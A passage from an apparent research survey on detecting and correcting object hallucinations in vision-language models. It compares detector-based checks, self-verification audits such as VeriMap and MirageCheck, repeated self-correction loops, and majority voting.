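Suppose *M* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.7. If three of the four boxes land on the same spot with an overlap of 0.8, *R* is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the final score is 0.41. If all four land in different places, ρ is 0.25 and SSAV also sets *u* to 0.25, so the final score falls to 0.13. The test might not catch a false box that covers most of the picture, because boxes that large would overlap whatever the wording.

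For yes-or-no questions, SSAV uses the score to shift the balance between "yes" and "no", so a confident model can keep its answer, whereas Woodpecker overrules the model. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that in one adversarial test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a moderate shift corrected 240 wrong answers and changed 109 right answers to wrong ones. Stronger shifts corrected more errors, but the number of new errors grew faster.

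As with self-checking, the gain depends on how good the model already is. In the adversarial setting, Woodpecker raised MiniGPT-4's average accuracy over three image collections from 64.8% to 77.2%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 79.9% to 83.1%. When the absent objects were random and therefore easier to reject, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.5%.

On descriptions, SSAV lowered LLaVA's CHAIR-S from 49.4% to 32.8%. Deleting the same number of object claims at random lowered it only to 43.4%, so the detector does identify invented objects. But asking LLaVA itself seems to identify them at least as well. The table compares SSAV with the version of CLOSE in which Wang and Lai asked LLaVA only direct questions and refused 20% of mentions.

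| Who answers | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Annotated objects still mentioned | AUC, real against invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT (SSAV) | 49.4% → 32.8% | 13.8% → 8.2% | 75.7% | 0.85 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 50.0% → 30.6% | 14.0% → 7.8% | 76.4% | 0.93 |

The gap in AUC is large, even though the two experiments used different sets of 500 COCO images and CLOSE intervenes during writing while SSAV edits afterwards. An independent checker helps little if it is less accurate than the model it checks. SSAV uses a small version of a detector from 2022, so a better detector might reverse the result.

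### The same claims, with and without tools

The cleanest way to measure what outside evidence adds is to have one model judge the same claims with and without it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision as judges, on claims from 400 captions and answers. Their system, UNIHD, collects evidence from Grounding DINO, a web search, and a program that reads text in images, then gives it to the judge along with the image. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OmniHallu*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1 on newer drafts.

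| Judge | True claims accepted, without → with tools | False claims accepted, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision | 85% → 84% | 33% → 28% |
| GPT-4V | 78% → 78% | 20% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% → 80% | 26% → 23% |

In all three cases, the tools helped the judge catch a few more false claims while rejecting almost no additional true ones. That is a better balance than most of the self-checking systems achieve, though the gain is modest. The tools helped most with text in the image, which the judge couldn't read reliably, and with facts about the world that it couldn't have known. Web search gives the judge an outside source for facts, which Chain-of-Verification lacked until later researchers added retrieved passages to its checking step. The tools hardly helped with attributes such as colour, because UNIHD has no special tool for them and asks the judge itself.

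UNIHD can also fail. In one published case, GPT-4V followed wrong evidence from a tool, and in another it kept its original verdict despite correct evidence.

These comparisons probably understate the value of an independent checker, because most of the drafts came from models other than the one checking them. GPT-4V, for example, was already an independent checker when it judged LLaVA's captions without tools. The PROVE study of medical images came closer to testing independence. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged Claude Opus 4.6's answers much better than Claude did. Some of that gap may come from GPT-5.4's skill with medical images, but a strong second vision-language model could still be worth more than a detector.

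OmniHallu uses both. A newer version of Grounding DINO checks objects, three vision-language models vote on everything else, and a language model weighs the evidence. With GPT-4.1 weighing the evidence, OmniHallu did no better than UNIHD on image descriptions. The average of its F1 scores for true and false claims was 78.4, compared with 78.9 for UNIHD and 76.9 for GPT-4.1 alone. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.2 raised the average to 83.0, a bigger gain than either set of tools had brought.

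Relations were the hardest claims to check and objects the easiest. Yang and colleagues also examined 50 mistakes on each task. Most of the mistakes with images involved small or half-hidden objects, which the detector often missed, or subtle differences in attributes. Majority voting can't correct these mistakes when all the voters make them.

Running the extra models also takes more time and money. GPT-4.1 alone took about 3 seconds and $0.02 per sample, UNIHD took 12 seconds and $0.08, and OmniHallu took 15 seconds and $0.12. Yang and colleagues reduced this to 6 seconds and $0.05 by training a small model to decide the easy cases and forward only the doubtful third.

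### A closer look at the same picture

Enlarging part of the image and asking the first model again needs fewer resources than using a second model. Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, do this for claims that seem doubtful. They estimate doubt from four signals: how uncertain the model is about each word, how widely its attention is spread over the image, how much repeated answers differ, and how often it uses hedging words such as "possibly". If the combined score is too high, the system finds regions that received little attention, enlarges them by 1.5 or 2 times and asks a specific question about each. It can repeat this up to three times.

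In one of their examples, the model gives an 85% probability that there is a fork on a cluttered table, although there is none. An enlarged crop of the middle of the table shows no fork, and the probability falls to 42%. After another round, it falls to 12%.

They tested only one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On 3,000 adversarial POPE questions, its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 80.6%. The unaided score is surprisingly low, since the older Qwen2-VL has scored 87.27% in this setting without correction. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers imply an F1 of about 80% for the unaided model, while the paper gives 77.5%. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 38.5% to 28.7%, a difference of only nine or ten answers out of 96.

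An enlarged crop contains nothing that was not in the photograph, but it can give the model new evidence when the mistake involves an object too small to make out before. When Sanogo and Ardiccioni removed the enlarged crops and had the model look at the original image again, accuracy reached 78.1%. The crops therefore added 2.5 points, a little over half of the gain, and the rest came from the other steps, which amount to another attempt.

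The gains on different kinds of error fit this explanation. On MMHal-Bench, errors about attributes fell by 12.2 points and errors about relations by 5.4. Sanogo and Ardiccioni acknowledge that magnification gives no new evidence when the model sees the details but misinterprets them, for example by mistaking a walking person for a runner.

A question about a crop covers only part of the image, so a "no" is weaker evidence than a "no" from the whole image. There may be a fork at the edge of the table even if there is none in the middle. The system can also crop the wrong region, because it chooses regions using the attention of the model that made the mistake. The extra attempts raise the time per answer from about 3 seconds to 8.

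*R-CoV* (2026) chooses the region more directly, by asking the model where the object is. LLaVA-1.5 marked a hand when asked to locate a handbag it had invented, and a skier when asked to locate an invented backpack. When it looked at the image again with the boxes drawn on it, its new descriptions of those regions mentioned neither object. Grounding DINO, an outside detector, often draws boxes for objects that don't exist, although *R-CoV* argues that an outside detector couldn't. If it draws none, that already counts against the claim that the object is there. A more useful difference is that the model's own box can show what it mistook for a handbag.

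## VeriMap measures how often models accept their own wrong answers

Checking an answer with a detector or a second model takes extra time and money, so many systems ask the original model whether its own answer is right. Jin and colleagues, a different team from the one behind V-Loop, measured how reliable this is on medical images. They published their audit, VeriMap, in May 2026 and later added newer models and their own method for catching errors. The revised audit covers six open models and five sets of medical questions: VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA, PMC-VQA and MedXpert-QA.

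Each model answers every question once. In a fresh context, the researchers then show the same model the image, the question and that answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. Another language model decides whether the answer was actually right by comparing it with the reference answer. VeriMap's self-check is simpler than LogicCheckGPT's or V-Loop's because it doesn't turn the answer into a new question.

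On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers and about 81% of their correct ones. The table's figures for correct answers are calculated from the published balanced accuracy.

| Model | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 70% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 93% | 53.2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 64% | 58.8% |
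| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 83% | 52.9% |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 80% | 56.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 97% | 52.7% |

Every model accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones, but only by 5 to 18 percentage points. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted almost all of its answers. Phi-4 rejected the most wrong answers, but also more than a third of its correct ones. Medical training didn't make the check reliable, since two of the three medical models have the lowest balanced accuracy in the table.

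How often models accepted their wrong answers also depended on the type of question. In the May version, which used older releases of some of the models, the check worked best on questions about counts and sizes, though several models still accepted 50% to 70% of their wrong answers. On differential diagnosis, which means choosing among conditions that could explain a finding, some models accepted 95% to 100%. False acceptance also rose on harder questions, where doctors would most need the check. When a model's error rate was 10 percentage points higher, it accepted about 2 percentage points more of its wrong answers, while the share of correct answers it rejected hardly changed.

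### An accepted answer is still more likely to be wrong

The models' first answers were right 41.2% of the time. As an illustration, suppose a single model has this accuracy and the average acceptance rates. Out of 1,000 answers, 412 are right and 588 are wrong. The check accepts about 335 of the right answers and 417 of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer has a chance of being right of

335 / (335 + 417) ≈ 45%

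Acceptance raises the user's confidence by less than four percentage points and multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 0.81/0.71, or about 1.15. A rejection is slightly more informative, because only about 31% of rejected answers are right.

No model has exactly these averages, and the result depends on the starting accuracy. With the same acceptance rates, if 80% of a model's answers were right, 82% of the answers it accepted would be right. A user who sees only the accepted answers may think the check works well, but it would have raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

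### Models accept their own errors more than other models' errors

A high false acceptance rate could mean that a model accepts most answers, whether or not they are its own. The May version tried to show a closer link between answering and checking by reporting that the odds of a wrong verdict were 57 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This ratio is weak evidence of shared mistakes, because a checker that accepted 90% of all answers at random would have a ratio of 81. It would be wrong about 90% of the wrong answers (odds of 9 to 1) and 10% of the right ones (odds of 1 to 9).

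The revised version has a better test. Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them without being told which model had written each one. They then compared how often a model accepted its own errors with how often it accepted other models' errors, allowing for how generally lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

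All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. If a model accepts half of other models' wrong answers, the odds are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 2.32 then means odds of 2.32 to 1 for its own wrong answers, so it accepts about 70% of them. A ratio of 8.53 means it accepts about 90%.

A model might favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong, perhaps because it is more likely to accept its own wording. To test this, the researchers drew a smaller sample of 1,200 answers, half of them correct, and again had every model judge all of them. The last two columns below show how many percentage points more often each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

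| Model | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance, wrong answers | Extra acceptance, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

The models favoured their own correct answers by about 10 points on average, and their own wrong answers by nearly 18. Jin and colleagues conclude that a model's general preference for its own answers can't fully explain why it favours its wrong ones. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that models favour their own errors, because more than half of the average difference between the two preferences comes from Gemma-4. For three of the six models, the difference was close to zero or went the other way.

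*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reexamines four well-known studies of text models that judge their own writing, and attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty. A model tends to get questions wrong when they are hard for it, and it also judges other answers to hard questions badly, so some apparent favouritism is noise. The VeriMap comparison is less open to this objection because its statistical model accounts for how hard each question is for each checker.

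A model gives an answer because it rates that answer as likely, and it probably uses much the same estimate when asked whether the answer is correct. It may therefore accept its own wrong answers even if it doesn't recognize or prefer its own writing. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a text model had more trouble detecting its own wrong answers than wrong answers the researchers supplied. On a scale where 0 means no ability to tell right from wrong, it scored 5.08 on unrelated answers, 2.57 on plausible errors from the researchers and 1.78 on its own errors, which it had already rated as likely. The check worked less well when the wrong answers were more plausible.

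### The checker does use the image

One common explanation for false acceptance is that the checking model barely uses the image and judges only whether the answer sounds reasonable. The May version of VeriMap supported this explanation, which it called the lazy verifier. Measurements of the models' internal activity suggested that the image had less influence when a model checked an answer than when it wrote one. But a checking prompt also contains the proposed answer and extra instructions, so the image should account for a smaller share of the model's attention anyway.

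The revised version tests the idea more directly by swapping the image after the model has accepted an answer. After the swap, 66.4% of false acceptances and 70.4% of true ones survived. All of them should have survived if the model ignored the image, so the image affected about a third of the verdicts, but it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The swap overturned a slightly smaller share of true acceptances than of false ones. It should have overturned more of the true ones if they relied on evidence in the picture and the false ones relied on the answer's plausibility.

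A follow-up experiment replaced each image with the most similar other image in the same dataset, almost always one with the same type of question. The checker still accepted 74.3% of the wrong answers it had accepted before and 79.6% of the right ones. Some of these acceptances should persist, because two similar chest X-rays may both show a normal heart, so Jin and colleagues no longer take these results to mean that the checker ignores the image.

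The checker may look at the wrong part of the image. SLAKE includes boxes that mark the relevant region of some images, so to test this, the researchers either drew the box on the image or cropped the image to it. Drawing the box lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of correct answers by 6.4, so the models rejected more answers but were barely better at telling right from wrong. Cropping lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points and of correct answers by 23.8. The crop may have removed surroundings that the models needed, such as the opposite lung for comparison.

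With only 194 cases from 42 images, neither test rules out a moderate benefit. Enlarged crops did help Qwen2.5-VL-7B in Sanogo and Ardiccioni's experiments, but those involved everyday objects that were too small to make out. A larger view won't necessarily help a model that can't recognize pneumonia.

### A fresh attempt usually repeats the error

Another common explanation is that the proposed answer influences the checker. If so, hiding that answer and asking the original question again should often produce a correct answer. When VeriMap tested this on questions that a model had got wrong, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

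Jin and colleagues also rescored the new answers to 1,503 of these questions and found that 8.3% were right, 75.7% contained the same error, and 16.0% were wrong in a different way or impossible to classify. Even on questions with two possible answers, where switching would normally be enough to correct a mistake, only 13.9% of the new answers were right.

Hiding the draft did help Chain-of-Verification on text, but that method also changes the question. In VeriMap, the model answers the same question about the same image, so it has to repeat the step it got wrong the first time.

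Much newer models also repeat their mistakes. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) describes a task in which models locate points to click. A second call to the same model gave the same wrong point for 83% of GPT-6.1's errors, 73% of Gemini 3.8's and 64% of Sonnet 5.5's. A different model gave the same wrong point for 39% of GPT-6.1's errors, 48% of Gemini 3.8's and 29% of Sonnet 5.5's. Some mistakes may come from the picture itself, since different models often make them too, but many are specific to one model.

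### Agreement bias and Self-Grounded Verification

Models can be too lenient even with work that isn't their own. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this agreement bias, a strong tendency to approve whatever they review. They gave 13 vision-language models screenshots and action records from about 1,300 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites and computers, and had the models judge each attempt. Some models accepted more than half of the failed attempts, including attempts by agents built on different and weaker models.

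In one example, an agent was asked to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, added an item to the shopping cart and stopped without comparing prices or paying. The checking models approved the attempt and gave reasons for calling it correct. Asking them for step-by-step reasoning hardly helped, and neither did taking a majority vote over eight verdicts. On failed attempts in one of the two test environments, a single verdict was right only 48% of the time, which is not often enough for voting to help.

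Their remedy, Self-Grounded Verification (SGV), has two steps. The model first describes how such a task is normally done, given the task and the starting screen but not the agent's attempt. It then uses that description to judge the attempt. For the shopping task, the description might include sorting the results by price and completing the purchase, so the missing steps stand out. When the researchers combined both steps in one prompt, the models tended to tailor the description to the attempt.

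| Checking model | Failed attempts accepted, without → with SGV | Successful attempts accepted, without → with SGV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% → 35% | 96% → 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% → 24% | 94% → 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% → 22% | 90% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 22% → 13% | 86% → 85% |

This is a worthwhile tradeoff for all four models. Some of the lost acceptances may not be mistakes, because the automatic scoring rules counted an attempt as successful if the agent bought the first result and it happened to be the cheapest.

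SGV is less useful when the model misreads the image. In one of the remaining failures, both the agent and the checking model miscounted the objects in a picture. Describing how to do the task, including the need to count the objects, wouldn't make the model count correctly. The same limitation probably explains SGV's modest results on the medical questions, where it lowered the average false acceptance rate from 71.0% to 59.4% and raised balanced accuracy only from 55.2% to 57.3%. It helped Qwen3-VL and Lingshu considerably but made Phi-4 worse, raising its false acceptance rate from 46% to 58%.

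### MirageCheck looks for the difference between two answers

Jin and colleagues designed MirageCheck to make the model collect evidence that could show its answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers that the heart in a chest X-ray is normal in size, and accepts that answer when asked to check it. MirageCheck then has the same model answer the question again in a fresh context, and this time it says the heart is enlarged. A simple vote between the two answers would be tied. MirageCheck uses the disagreement to decide what to look for, in three stages.

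1. Contrast. The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question whose answer would separate them, such as "How wide is the heart compared with the chest?"
2. Measure. In a fresh context, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer. It reports that the heart takes up a little more than half the width of the chest.
3. Bind. The model sees this observation and the two answers in random order, with nothing to show which was the original. It chooses the answer that the observation supports. Doctors usually take a heart wider than half the chest as a sign of enlargement, so it should choose "enlarged".

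The choice differs from the original answer, so MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance. If the model had chosen "normal", the acceptance would have stood. The second answer is used only to define the test, so it can be wrong without doing harm, as long as it leads to a useful question.

Keeping the original answer anonymous prevents the model from siding with whichever answer the prompt presents as the proposal. This could matter because Phi-4 often accepted whichever answer it was asked to check. The researchers took 255 cases in which it had accepted one answer and asked it to check the rival answer instead. It accepted the rival too in 73% of them. In 68 of the 255 cases, one answer was "yes" and the other was "no", and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of those.

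Even so, hiding information accounts for only a small part of the gain. On PathVQA, false acceptance rose by 3 points when the model could see the rival answers during the Measure stage. It rose by about 1 point, which could be due to chance, when the model knew in the Bind stage which answer was the original.

The method can fail at any stage. The question may be irrelevant, the model may misjudge the width of the heart, or it may not know that a heart wider than half the chest is too wide. A small experiment shows how serious the last kind of failure can be. Jin and colleagues took 40 images with a marked region and asked questions such as whether the region's centre was in the left or right half of the image. They then gave five models a proposed answer to check, sometimes with the exact coordinate needed to check it.

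| Fact supplied | Correct verdicts, of all attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| The other coordinate, such as height for a left-or-right question | 44% |
| The coordinate needed | 57% |

Only the relevant fact helped, which supports the idea behind the Contrast stage. But models given the coordinate still reached the right verdict only 57% of the time, or 60% if unreadable verdicts are left out. Guessing would score 50%, because half of the proposed answers were correct. These models only had to compare a number with the midpoint, not interpret the image, so better observations can't help much unless the model can use them correctly.

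### Fewer wrong answers accepted, and fewer right ones

In the main results, MirageCheck lowers the average false acceptance rate to 39.5% and raises balanced accuracy to 61.2%. These figures imply that it accepts about 62% of correct answers, compared with 81% for the ordinary check. It can only lower this share, because it withdraws acceptances but never restores an answer that the first check rejected.

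The published averages don't quite agree. According to the abstract of the current version, MirageCheck accepts 14.6 points fewer wrong answers than SGV, but in the main results table SGV averages about 58.9%, which makes the gap 19.4 points. The 14.6-point gap matches a separate set of per-model results, averaged below. Those results cover the same six models and five datasets as the main table, so they should give the same figures.

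| Check, averaged from the results for each model | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 71.0% | 81.4% | 55.2% |
| SGV | 59.4% | 74.0% | 57.3% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 64.5% | 59.8% |

The true share of wrong answers accepted is therefore around 40% to 45%, a clear improvement at either end of that range. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 answers, the rates in this table would remove about 154 wrong answers and 70 right ones from the accepted group. An accepted answer would then have about a 50% chance of being right, up from 45%. With the main table's figures, the chance would be about 52%.

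MirageCheck's gain depends on which acceptances it withdraws, not just how many. On PMC-VQA, it raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 64.2%, while withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random lowered it to 55.3%. A simpler method, which withdraws an acceptance whenever a fresh answer disagrees with the original, reached 58.2%.

That simpler method reduced false acceptance from 72.5% to 64.9%, while MirageCheck reduced it to 40.3%. MirageCheck can withdraw an acceptance only when it has a rival answer, so if both methods used the same fresh answers, it could not have withdrawn more acceptances than the simpler method. It must therefore produce rival answers more often, and part of its advantage may come from how it gets them rather than from the three stages that follow.

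MirageCheck also needs about nine model calls per question. To test whether the extra calls alone explained the gain, the researchers compared it with a majority vote over nine ordinary checks and with a method based on nine fresh answers. Neither came close to MirageCheck's results, and the method using fresh answers accepted 99.6% of wrong answers. A fairer test would use nine varied answers, because the researchers had turned off random sampling for this comparison and the model would have given nearly the same answer each time.

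On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, the method accepted fewer wrong answers than SGV but rejected so many correct ones that balanced accuracy was lower for five of the six models. This is probably because the questions depend on medical knowledge as well as on what the image shows. Careful measurement can show that a heart is enlarged, but not which of five diseases best explains it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that MirageCheck doesn't help when the answer depends on information outside the image, such as a patient's history or laboratory results.

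### Everyday images and larger models

These rates don't carry over directly to ordinary photographs. Jin and colleagues found lower false acceptance on general images, and when Wang and Lai asked models directly about invented objects, the rates were 38% to 56%, compared with an average of 71% here. These models recognize a clock more easily than a disease, and they were trained on far more pictures of clocks.

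The six models are also small, at roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might check its answers better. In the May version, larger checkers from the same family accepted significantly fewer wrong answers for Qwen, Gemma and MedGemma, but not for Lingshu. Checkers from other families lowered false acceptance by about 12 to 20 points, but the overall share of wrong verdicts fell by only 2 to 5 points, so these checkers probably also rejected more correct answers.

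Among frontier models, checks seem to work better when the checker is more capable and when it didn't write the answer itself. In the medical tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.4 reached an AUC of 80.1% when it checked its own answers, while Claude, Gemini and Qwen reached 64% to 65% on theirs. GPT-5.4 still did worse on its own answers than on those of the other three models. Averaged over all four, the AUC was 72.6% for self-checking and 82.1% when another model did the checking. *When to Rethink* (2026) likewise reports that a separate judge improves answers about everyday images, and that stronger judges help more.

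Greater ability could make some errors harder for a model to catch. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues had text models choose between their own answer and another model's when only one was right. Better models usually preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But when Qwen2.5-72B got a mathematics problem wrong and the other model got it right, Qwen still preferred its own answer 86% of the time. A strong model's few errors tend to be on hard problems, where a wrong solution can look convincing. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found that stronger models were better at checking work from other model families but worse at checking their own.

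In the experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues, longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem, which suggests that a model can find some of its mistakes by working through the question again. But extra reasoning doesn't always make a model good at checking its own work. On difficult mathematics in *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

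In the click-location task in *From Seeing to Reporting*, which used recent systems, comparing two answers from GPT-6.1 caught 4 of its 23 errors, while comparing its answer with another model's caught 14. Using a second model also flagged more answers overall, so part of the difference comes from greater strictness. When the researchers adjusted both methods to accept the same share of answers, using a second model caught 9 errors and using GPT-6.1 alone caught 6.

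## What happens when the loop is repeated

A check that misses an error once might catch it the next time, so some systems have the model check its answer, answer again and repeat. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds of this with the six models in VeriMap, on 200 questions per model from each of their five medical datasets. Average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%.

### How an accepted error stays in place

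The model in the earlier example, which calls an enlarged heart normal and then accepts its own answer, might explain that the outline of the heart is within normal limits. The answering model's next prompt would then contain its old answer, the word "CORRECT" and that explanation. The picture is unchanged, but the text now supports the error twice, both times based on the same model's judgment. A false acceptance in this loop therefore also influences the next answer, whereas in a loop that only edits a description, it just leaves an error such as the invented clock in place.

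The loop corrects an error only if the check rejects the wrong answer and the model then finds the right one. In the single-round tests, the models rejected 29% of their wrong answers, and a fresh attempt at a question they had got wrong succeeded 8.3% of the time. Multiplying these rates suggests that one round would correct about 2.4% of wrong answers. Over five rounds, the loop corrected between 1.5% and 5.9%, depending on the dataset. For between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, the final answer was still wrong and the check accepted it.

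The loop can also turn right answers into wrong ones, and it doesn't take many of these to lower overall accuracy. At the average rates from the single-round tests, the first check on 1,000 answers rejects about 171 of the 588 wrong ones and 77 of the 412 right ones. If the model corrects 8.3% of the rejected wrong answers, it gains 14 right answers. Accuracy then falls if the model changes more than 14 of the 77 rejected right answers (about 18%).

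The prompt's wording may have made such changes more likely. It gives the model the verdict, then asks it to look again and "provide a corrected answer". The published template makes this request whatever the verdict, so if the loop continues after an acceptance, a model could read that its answer is correct and still try to change it.

A stricter checker can lose more accuracy when the loop is repeated. In a separate five-round run on 696 questions from two of the datasets, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 17.2 points of accuracy, while HuatuoGPT-Vision's accuracy changed by only 0.3 points. In the single-round tests, Qwen had rejected 30% of its right answers and HuatuoGPT 3%. A check that accepts almost every answer leaves both errors and right answers unchanged.

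Jin and colleagues then replaced the plain check with MirageCheck, which withdraws an acceptance unless a separate observation of the image supports the answer. This prevented the harm but barely improved accuracy, which ended at 41.27%, about four more right answers out of 6,000 than at the start. Final accuracy was higher than with the plain check in 21 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset and lower in seven. Nearly half of the average advantage came from two combinations, Qwen3-VL and Phi-4 on VQA-RAD, where MirageCheck finished 25.5 and 12.5 points ahead.

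MirageCheck reduced the average share of initially wrong questions on which a model had at least one wrong answer accepted within five rounds, from 87.67% with the plain check to 42.72%. The effect varied widely by model. With MirageCheck, the share stayed between 81% and 99% for MedGemma but was below 3% on every dataset for Phi-4. Phi-4's result is hard to reconcile with the single-round tests, where MirageCheck accepted about 38% of its wrong answers. Five rounds can't contain fewer false acceptances than the first round alone, so the loop probably handled some verdicts differently from the single-round tests.

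MirageCheck rejects more right answers than the plain check does, so it is also unclear why accuracy held up. Its feedback may give the model a better reason to keep a right answer, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Text models also talked themselves out of right answers

Repeated self-correction had already given disappointing results on text. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again. They tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The table shows the models' accuracy.

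| Model and task | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per task, so some of the smaller drops amount to three or four questions and could be due to chance. The drops for Llama 2, and for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, are far too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so asking a model to review its answer can push it towards another option.

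Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tasks because they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so a model that had answered correctly could not switch to a wrong answer. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key too, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. The answer key accounts for nearly all of that gain, because each question has five options, and replacing wrong answers with random picks from the remaining options would reach about 88% after two more guesses.

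A poor first prompt can also make self-correction look useful. On a task that requires text to include given concepts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

A little algebra shows when further rounds are worthwhile. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *u* the share of wrong answers that a round corrects, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. After one round, accuracy is

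*p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*u*

If *u* and *s* stay the same, repeating the round moves accuracy towards *u*/(*u* + *s*), wherever it started. A loop that lowers accuracy in its first round will therefore lower it further in the second. At the rates Tie and colleagues measured for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HotpotQA, accuracy would level off at 88.6%, barely above where it started, so more rounds of Chain-of-Verification would have added almost nothing. In practice, *u* probably falls over successive rounds, because the model corrects its easier mistakes first.

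Since 2023, developers have used reinforcement learning to train text models to revise their work as they reason, instead of relying on prompts to review a finished answer. These models sometimes write that they have made a mistake and start again, which researchers call an "aha moment". Developers later trained vision-language models in a similar way.

### Voting beats choosing

Generating more answers can help without any checking if the system picks the most common one. Huang and colleagues compared this kind of voting with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticized one another's solutions to GSM8K problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. With six responses, voting scored 85.3% and the debate 83.2%. With nine, voting rose to 88.2%, while the debate, now in its second round, scored 83.0%.

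Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, made a similar comparison with images. They tested five open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to reason about pictures. The questions were 754 geometry problems from GeoQA and 1,000 problems from MathVista, which includes charts, diagrams and photographs. Each model wrote several answers to each question. The researchers then either took the most common answer or showed the model all its answers and asked it to choose the best. The table gives accuracy with eight answers per question, except in the "one answer" column, which is for a single attempt without sampling.

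| Model | GeoQA, one answer | GeoQA, own choice | GeoQA, vote | MathVista, own choice | MathVista, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9% | 31.2% | 35.1% | 41.5% | 56.4% |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7% | 45.8% | 46.9% | 61.1% | 66.0% |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2% | 23.5% | 48.3% | 48.4% | 65.6% |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3% | 52.3% | 57.7% | 70.5% | 74.0% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1% | 58.9% | 62.1% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

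Voting won all ten comparisons here and nine of ten with four answers per question. On GeoQA, voting raised accuracy by an average of 6.2 points, while the models' own choices lowered it by 1.5. VLAA-Thinker-3B caused that loss. It scored 23.5%, when choosing at random among its answers should have scored close to 44%, which suggests a cause other than poor judgement. Wu and colleagues note that the two VLAA models tended to solve the problem again when asked to choose. Without VLAA-Thinker-3B, the average gain was 3.3 points from choosing and 6.7 from voting.

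Voting can do better than checking because it only requires the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question about an angle. Three are 40°, which is right, and the other five are 30°, 50°, 55°, 70° and 110°. 40° wins the vote even though most of the answers are wrong. To choose correctly by checking, the model would have to distinguish one of the three sound solutions from five wrong ones that it also produced. More samples make the vote more reliable but also give the checker more wrong solutions to reject. Voting loses its advantage when the model makes the same mistake every time, as with TACO's paraphrases.

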